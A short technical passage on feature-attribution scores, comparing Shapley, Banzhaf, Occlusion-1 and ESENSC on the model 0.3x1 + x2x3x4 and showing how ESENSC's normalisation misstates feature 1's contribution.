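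ESENSC can also misstate how much each feature contributes. The next table again uses the model $0.3\,x_1 + x_2x_3x_4$, whose output rises by 1.3.

| Score | Feature 1 | Features 2, 3 and 4, each | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 0.3 | 0.333 | 1.3 |
| Banzhaf value | 0.3 | 0.25 | 1.05 |
| Occlusion-1 | 0.3 | 1 | 3.3 |
| ESENSC | 0.175 | 0.375 | 1.3 |

Feature 1 adds 0.3 to the output whatever the other features do, and every score except ESENSC gives it 0.3. ESENSC starts with 0.3, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, which sum to 0.5 too much, so it subtracts 0.125 from each. This lowers feature 1's score to 0.175. Hiraki and colleagues give an example in which the same adjustment makes a feature's score negative, although the feature never lowers the output.

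When feature scores are used for accounting, a correct total does not guarantee that the individual scores are correct. The Shapley and Banzhaf values both attribute 0.3 to feature 1, but the Shapley values add up to the whole increase of 1.3, while the Banzhaf values leave 0.25 of it unexplained.
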